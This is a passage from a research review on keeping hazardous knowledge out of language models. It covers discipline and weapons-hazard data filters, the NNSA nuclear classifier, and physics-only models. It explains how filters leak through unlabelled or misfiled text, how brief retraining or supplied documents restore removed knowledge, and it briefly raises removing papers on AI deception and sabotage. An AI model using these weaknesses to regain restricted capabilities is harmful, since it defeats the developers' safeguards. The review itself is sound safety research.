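| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can do without nuclear papers. In their explanation, a larger model has already learned this, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics depends on training on texts about the subject.

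The average could hide a different trend for nuclear physics, but Lisp can't account for the whole decline. Between 800 million and 5 billion parameters, GRAM's three ratios fell by a total of 0.22. Lisp's ratio started at only 0.07, so at least 0.15 of the fall came from cybersecurity and nuclear physics combined. The published averages don't show how much came from each. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

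Roland and colleagues point out that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio fell. The ratio compares each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and the largest models used about 10,000 times as much training compute as the smallest. For someone worried about what a model can do, its absolute ability matters more than this ratio.

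The larger models also regained less of a removed subject when Roland and colleagues retrained them on a small sample of it. This is partly because the test always used a sample of about 0.5 million tokens, which was 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest models' corpus but only 0.2% in the largest models'.

### When half the labels are missing

The experiments above relied on every nuclear paper having a correct label. Not every paper in a real collection has one, so Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from half of the training text and trained models with 400 million parameters on the result. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, which let half of the nuclear papers into the training data. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and trained every module along with the ordinary weights.

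| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

This is probably the most important result for anyone who plans to filter by discipline. A filter with complete labels had a ratio of about 0.50 at this size, in the models that kept virology. The unlabelled papers raised it to 0.85, which is about 70% of the way back to the baseline:

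(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The calculation is rough because the two averages cover slightly different subjects. Still, the filter blocked half of the text on each subject but kept only about 30% of its effect. It missed roughly 10 million tokens per subject, or 0.12% of the corpus.

GRAM did much better, probably because an unlabelled nuclear paper mostly changes the module that already specialises in nuclear physics. The same effect helped selective gradient masking handle unlabelled Spanish. Brief retraining reduced GRAM's advantage from 0.25 to 0.09, so some of the knowledge that GRAM seemed to remove was easy to restore.

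A filter treats a paper filed under another subject much as it treats a paper with no label. If the paper on colliding neutron stars is listed only under astrophysics, a filter that drops arXiv's two nuclear archives will keep it. A filter that drops nuclear journals will also keep it if it appeared in an astronomy journal. This can happen without any labeling mistake, because astrophysics is an accurate label for the paper.

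GRAM would help less with such papers than the experiment suggests, for two reasons. First, GRAM must be told which labels are missing. The neutron star paper has a label, and if the developer treats astrophysics as general text, the ordinary weights will learn the paper's nuclear physics directly. To prevent this, the developer would have to mark border categories such as nuclear astrophysics and fusion as unlabelled, which would be easy if the developer knew where the borders were.

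The other is that Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the unlabelled papers resembled the labelled ones, but misfiled papers differ systematically from the rest of their field. A nuclear module that had learned from reactor and accelerator experiments might not help much in predicting a paper about stars, and the ordinary weights would then learn more of its content. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a subject for future research.

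They also leave open whether entanglement makes filtering itself unworkable. For example, biology and virology may be so closely related that a developer can't remove one without giving up too much of the other. GRAM wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still have to choose which text to send to the module. Nuclear physics poses a similar problem because it shares methods with other fields. Nuclear theorists use their own version of density functional theory, and a model could learn the general approach from papers on crystals.

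### Removing weapons text from a general corpus

A hazard filter removes dangerous content wherever it appears but keeps the rest of the field. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a classifier to score every document for harmful content and removed those above a threshold. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered corpora with the same number of documents.

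They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. It answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless examples, and weapons-related questions to produce harmful ones. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model with an F1 of 0.94.

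The filter reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Filtering had a real effect, since the margin of error on each score was 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage. The result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

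At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, on general exam questions, or in prose, code and mathematics. When they made the filter stricter, performance in chemistry and biology fell most, as we would expect if these subjects are closest to the text being removed. They didn't test ordinary physics separately or report results on nuclear questions alone, so we can't tell from their study whether a filter can remove nuclear weapons text and leave nuclear physics intact.

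Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to double-check the documents that the small classifier had flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. Instead, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used for testing. A physics classifier tested on clear-cut examples could fail in the same way.

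### Removing biological threats from a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues filtered only for biological threats, but their models were large enough to show a clearer effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filter's first stage was the word list described earlier, which passed about 92% of documents without further checks. A small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples then reviewed the flagged documents.

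They compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text. There, the second stage kept nearly half of the flagged documents, reducing the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

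O'Brien and colleagues found that both filters brought the models' scores on questions about biological threats down to near chance. The weak filter caused no noticeable loss of unrelated knowledge, while the strong one slightly lowered scores on a broad exam. The researchers were surprised that discarding so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

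The effect on biology is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with high school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the test covers the parts of biology that filtering was least likely to harm. They describe the effects on general knowledge as minor, and they claim no net loss only for subjects outside biology.

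After O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, the models still did worse than the unfiltered model on the threat questions. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model, by contrast, needed only 0.1 million tokens to relearn medicine. The first study used exam questions, while the second measured loss on medical articles and used much smaller models. Even so, the gap is too large for either number to serve as a general estimate of how much text it takes to undo a filter.

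Filtering didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the questions, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when also given the abstracts. Filtering had left their general reading ability intact, so they could find the answers in the abstracts.

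This limits what any corpus filter can achieve for a model that can search the web, but it could also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who runs a filtered model on its own computers could give trusted users access to a database on the missing subject. A physics-only model could similarly work with a biologist by reading papers the biologist supplied.

### Telling a reactor question from a weapons question

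Neither study had to define a nuclear hazard precisely. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of test questions as their definition and say they don't tackle the harder problem of specifying the boundary. That boundary is especially difficult to draw in nuclear physics because the same principles apply to power reactors and weapons.

Anthropic has worked on the nuclear weapons hazard with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The NNSA tested Anthropic's models for a year, then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that monitors conversations with its Claude models.

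In a test on several hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must have been concerning, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. Concerning material is much rarer in real text. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, a rate that such a small test couldn't rule out. It would flag 95 concerning documents and 999 harmless ones.

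The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

The NNSA's signs describe conversations, which often reveal what the user is trying to do. A corpus filter would have less information about intent, because a textbook chapter on fission is the same whatever its reader intends. A developer would have to judge each document by its contents.

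Outsiders can check a field filter more easily than a hazard filter. Anyone can look up which papers arXiv lists under Nuclear Theory and object to the choice. The NNSA's list came from people with access to classified information, who prepared a version they could share with a company. A small developer without such a partner could still remove the field, but would have trouble knowing whether a hazard filter had removed the right documents.

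### Which aims these filters serve

Both approaches aim to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Removing the field suits a developer who has no use for nuclear physics and wants a boundary that outsiders can check. If the developer wants the model to help with reactors, medical isotopes or astrophysics, and has expert help in defining the hazard, a hazard filter is a better fit. Anthropic's conversation classifier limits what users can get from the model but doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge.

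A developer could also combine the two approaches by removing the nuclear archives and then running a hazard filter over the remaining physics and engineering to find dangerous text filed under other subjects. Hiding individual passages instead of whole papers would reduce the loss of harmless physics.

Removing nuclear physics, whether as a field or as a weapons hazard, does not prevent a model from learning about people. Nuclear physics papers contain no more psychology than other physics papers, and a weapons filter leaves nearly all writing about human behaviour in the corpus.

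Keeping a model from learning about AI would need a separate filter, though the same technique might work. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people, sabotage work or exploit flaws in their training. A model trained without descriptions of these strategies might be worse at them and less likely to try them. Chen and colleagues haven't tested this idea. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts than on broad tendencies, which gives some reason to doubt that it would make a model less likely to try these strategies.

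## Language models trained on physics papers

The filtering experiments mostly measured how poorly a model performed on the subject that researchers had removed. A physics-only model also has to be good at physics, but it would have far less text to learn from than a general model. A few existing models give some idea of how much this would hurt its performance.

### Training on arXiv papers from scratch

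In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026), an independent researcher, describes training a 1.36-billion-parameter model on arXiv papers. A physics allowlist would exclude much of the corpus, because Gupta chose all of mathematics and computer science, two statistics categories and only three physics categories: particle theory, particle phenomenology (which connects the theory to experiments) and quantum physics. The corpus therefore contained a lot about machine learning and very little about solids or stars.

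The papers came as LaTeX, the code that scientists use to typeset equations. Gupta dropped withdrawn papers, papers from before the 2000s, duplicates, damaged files and anything under 2,000 characters, then stripped out figures, references and formatting commands. This left 80 gigabytes of text. Gupta doesn't give the size of the raw files, so we can't tell what fraction was kept, but small changes to the cleaning rules greatly changed how much text remained. A program meant to remove papers in other languages also removed valid papers because they contained so much mathematics, a mistake that would affect theory papers most in a physics corpus.

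Gupta's data table lists the arXiv text at double weight and adds 50 gigabytes of mathematical web pages, which probably accounts for the roughly 200 gigabytes, or 52.18 billion tokens, used in the main training runs. In a trial on only 20 gigabytes, the loss fluctuated and then levelled off at a high value.

The finished model was good at predicting scientific text, with a perplexity of about 4.2, and had learned mathematical notation and the style of formal papers. It couldn't follow instructions or hold a conversation. Gupta didn't test whether its mathematics was correct, so we don't know whether it could solve a physics problem. The model trained on pieces of 768 tokens, which are too short to hold a long derivation.

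Hellert, Montenegro and Pollastro (2024) trained PhysBERT on a corpus much closer to physics-only, made up of 1.25 million arXiv papers from 61 physics categories. The model has 109 million parameters and started from random weights. It is an encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar passages, and it can't write text.

PhysBERT beat general encoders, including some three times its size, at grouping abstracts by category, recognising which papers cite each other and finding the passage that answers a question. The comparison favoured PhysBERT because Hellert and colleagues had fine-tuned it on examples of all three tasks. They had also used a general model, Llama 3, to write two million of the fine-tuning questions. Anyone building a physics-only model would have to avoid using such questions or check them carefully, since Llama 3 was trained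 on text from other disciplines.

### How many tokens the allowlists supply

PhysBERT's corpus came to 41 gigabytes, or 6.1 billion words. Combining this with Gupta's figures gives a rough number of tokens per physics paper:

- Text per billion tokens, from Gupta: 200 / 52.18 ≈ 3.83 gigabytes
- Tokens in PhysBERT's corpus: 41 / 3.83 ≈ 10.7 billion
- Tokens per paper: 10.7 billion / 1.25 million ≈ 8,560

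The table applies this to the narrow, middle and full arXiv allowlists. It starts from the number of papers on arXiv at the end of 2021, counted by primary category, and adds five years of papers at the 2021 rate. The last column uses a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Allowlist | Papers to 2021 | Added 2022–2026 | Tokens | Model size this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
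| Narrow | 610,000 | 149,000 | 6.5 billion | 325 million parameters |
| Middle | 883,000 | 229,000 | 9.5 billion | 475 million |
| Full | 1,135,000 | 339,000 | 12.6 billion | 630 million |

These figures are probably a little low, because the full list leaves out Mathematical Physics, which arXiv counts with mathematics, and submissions have grown since 2021. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, 2026) counts 18,660 astrophysics papers in 2025, up from about 14,500 in 2021. If every field had grown that much for all five years, the totals would rise by less than 7%. The number of tokens per paper matters more. Under Gupta's general rule of 3–4 gigabytes per billion tokens, each paper could have up to 10,900 tokens, which would give the full list 16 billion.

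General models train on far more text than either list supplies. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) reports that Llama 2, released in 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is about 160 times as many as the full list has and 300 times as many as the narrow list has, and developers have generally used more text since then. Even the research models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data filtered for biological threats used 550 billion tokens, 44 times as many as the full list has.

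Adding the rest of arXiv wouldn't close the gap. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) puts the total at 2,980,812 papers in March 2026, or about 25.5 billion tokens at the same length per paper. Sinatra and colleagues identified a wider physics literature of 5.6 million papers, which would supply 48 billion tokens if a developer could get the full text of them all and they were as long as arXiv papers. But many are behind paywalls, and some are probably chemistry papers.

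The web might supply more tokens than all the papers. Essential AI found a mathematics code on 116 million of its pages. If physics had as many pages, at 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 116 billion tokens, nine times as many as the full list of papers. Web pages, however, have the least reliable labels, so adding them would make the corpus larger but introduce more labeling mistakes.

A developer can also train on the same papers several times, as Hellert and colleagues did with ten passes, but a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Training data is also scarce for models restricted by date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, about half as many words as PhysBERT's corpus, and identifies data as the main constraint.

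### Adding neighbouring fields

Text from other fields might make up for any shortage of physics text. Richmond, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2025), in *FeynTune*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on ten different mixes of abstracts. They measured its perplexity on abstracts from high-energy theory, the mathematical side of particle physics.

Both versions of the model were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional sets of weights. One version added these throughout the model and the other only to its attention mechanism.

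| Abstracts used for fine-tuning | Number | Perplexity, LoRA throughout | Perplexity, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 11.20 | 11.20 |
| High-energy theory | 105,384 | 10.32 | 10.04 |
| 70% theory, 30% phenomenology and gravitation | 105,384 | 10.41 | 10.08 |
| All theory and gravitation | 168,897 | 10.00 | 10.04 |
| All theory and phenomenology | 237,780 | 9.90 | 10.04 |
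| All theory, phenomenology and gravitation | 301,293 | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| All theory and biology, plus some computer science | 301,293 | 9.93 | 10.00 |
| Phenomenology and gravitation, no theory | 105,384 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

Among models trained with LoRA, adding abstracts from neighbouring fields of physics to those from high-energy theory lowered perplexity from 10.32 to 9.83. The improvement could come from the extra training rather than from the content of the related fields. The larger mix had nearly three times as many abstracts, and every model went through its mix four times. With three processors each handling 16 abstracts per step, that is about 6,100 training steps for high-energy theory alone and 17,600 for the larger mix.

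The other rows also suggest this. Biology and computer science helped almost as much as neighbouring physics, and the margins of error on the two perplexities, 9.83 and 9.93, overlap. When Richmond and colleagues kept the number of abstracts at 105,384 but replaced some of the theory abstracts with ones from neighbouring physics, perplexity didn't improve. The larger mixes also made no difference when they applied LoRA only to the attention mechanism.

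One possible explanation is that the models with LoRA throughout were memorising abstracts. Their training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, which can happen when a model has memorised text from earlier passes. A larger mix would make memorising any one abstract less likely. Someone could separate the effect of size from that of subject by training on theory alone for 17,600 steps, but this would repeat the same abstracts about eleven times. The theory mix already had all the abstracts filed mainly under that category up to August 2024, and far too few have appeared since to triple it.

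None of this shows how a restricted model would perform, because Llama had already been trained on a huge amount of general text, including arXiv abstracts, before the fine-tuning. When prompted to finish one abstract, the original model added a false line giving a submitter's name and a date, in the style of an arXiv page. Fine-tuning on physics doesn't remove what such a model has learned about disease or politics. With LoRA the original weights are still there, so anyone could remove the added ones and recover the original Llama.

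Three physicists also rated how well the models completed abstracts, from 1 to 10. The original Llama averaged 3.75, the fine-tuned models about 5.2 and four commercial general models 7.5. The fine-tuned models used the right technical language but often got the physics wrong. The commercial models were probably much larger, so their higher scores don't show that broader training helps, but at the time a physicist would have been better off using one of them.

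One abstract, for a set of lectures, caused a problem because the program cut it off just after the initial "S" in a sentence naming the people who co-wrote some earlier lectures. All the fine-tuned models completed the initial as the name of a real string theorist. They may have learned the name from Llama's original corpus, but a physics-only corpus would also contain many such names.

### Whether narrow skills need broad training

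Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, examined more directly whether a model can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. They trained small neural networks to tell whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Four easy tasks each used a different set of four positions, and one hard task used all sixteen.

Of the 40 networks, 27 learned the hard task when trained on all five tasks, usually within 200 million examples. None learned it within 2 billion examples when trained on the hard task alone. This is probably because a network can solve the hard task by combining its answers to the easy ones. For instance, if three of the four sets have an odd number of ones, so does the whole. Without practice on the easy tasks, the network has to find the right sixteen positions all at once.

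Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. It also isn't clear which extra subjects a physics model would need. The networks in the experiment needed easier versions of the same skill. For physics, the equivalent would be arithmetic, calculus and introductory mechanics, which research papers assume the reader already knows. The result is a good reason to include textbooks and school mathematics in a physics corpus, but a much weaker reason to include biology.

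They also compared ways of making a small language model that specialises in the programming language Python. Cutting parts out of a general model and retraining it on Python took much less data than training a small model from scratch. This could be a good way around the shortage of physics text, but they didn't check what else the smaller model could still do. Cutting out random parts worked about as well as cutting out the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model's knowledge of Python isn't stored separately from everything else. So a general model cut down for physics could easily keep some of its knowledge of biology.

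Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for strong narrow models depend on what makes general models capable. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, it should be possible to build one with only the physics skills. If its abilities come from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow model may have trouble matching it. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

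### Tests on neighbouring disciplines

The most useful experiment for a developer would be to train a text-generating model from scratch on one discipline and then test it on neighboring disciplines. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Luo, Sun and Love trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model only on neuroscience papers, 1.3 billion tokens in total. They tested it on 200 pairs of abstracts, one real and one in which neuroscientists had changed the result. The model chose the abstract whose text it predicted better. It picked the real one 63% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts and 50% for guessing. It reached this score only with a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) built for neuroscience, which kept more technical terms whole.

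A small model can match experts at a narrow task after training on a fifth as much text as the narrow physics list would supply. But much larger general models scored about 15 percentage points higher, and choosing between two abstracts is very different from doing research. Luo and colleagues planned to test whether training on psychology would help with neuroscience, but they don't seem to have published such a test. It would be a good way to measure how much training on one field helps with a neighbouring one.

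*The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) offers some indirect evidence by comparing encoders trained on different kinds of text across tasks from several sciences. On ChemProt, where models classify relationships between chemicals and proteins, the general model BERT-Base scored 83.7 out of 100. PubMedBERT, trained on biomedical papers, scored 91.8, and MatBERT, trained on materials science, scored 88.2. On a battery task, all three scored between 96.3 and 96.6, so the biomedical model did about as well as the materials one.

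Each encoder was first fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task, so the scores partly measure how quickly it could learn and don't show that MatBERT had learned biochemistry from materials papers. BERT-Large, a larger general model, also scored 88.1 on ChemProt. Some of MatBERT's advantage may come from exposure to scientific writing in general. *MatSci-NLP* (2023) reports that most encoders trained on scientific text beat general BERT on materials science tasks, even when the text came from another science, and attributes this to the difference between scientific and everyday language.

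A proper test would need a control for writing style, like the general arXiv papers that Roland and colleagues included in their nuclear experiment. One model could train on the middle allowlist and another on an equal number of tokens from mathematics and computer science papers. If the first did much better on chemistry questions, physics papers would be the likely source of its chemistry knowledge.

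### Why physicists want their own models

Some physicists want specialised models for reasons other than keeping a model ignorant. In *Large Physics Models*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025) argue that commercial models may handle complicated mathematics and specialist knowledge poorly, and that physicists need control over the training data to make their results reproducible. They also want to protect private data and avoid depending on companies. Physicists can contribute by running experiments that produce data nobody else has.

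Barman and colleagues worry mainly about cost, since a physics model could be "dead on arrival" if companies release better general models before physicists finish building it. They think the risk is manageable because physicists have their own data, simulations and expertise. They recommend fine-tuning open general models first and developing more specialised ones later, as money and experience allow. This approach is sensible for building a useful research assistant, but not for the STEM AI proposal, which depends on the model never having learned about people.

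*Position: LLM for Physics Research Requires Domain-Specialized Training and Tooling* (2026) argues that general models lack physical intuition, such as a sense of when an approximation is safe, and that better prompts won't fix this. It recommends training models on physics reasoning and giving them tools that check answers against physical principles. A developer could do both with a general model, so this isn't an argument for leaving other subjects out of the training data.

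The argument that a physics-only model would be more capable has also become harder to make. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found that many apparent failures came from faulty evaluations and that the best general models scored close to the maximum. Benchmark questions are easier to mark than research, so a specialised model could still be better at the work physicists do. But a model trained only on 12.6 billion tokens of physics papers would first have to catch up with the general models.
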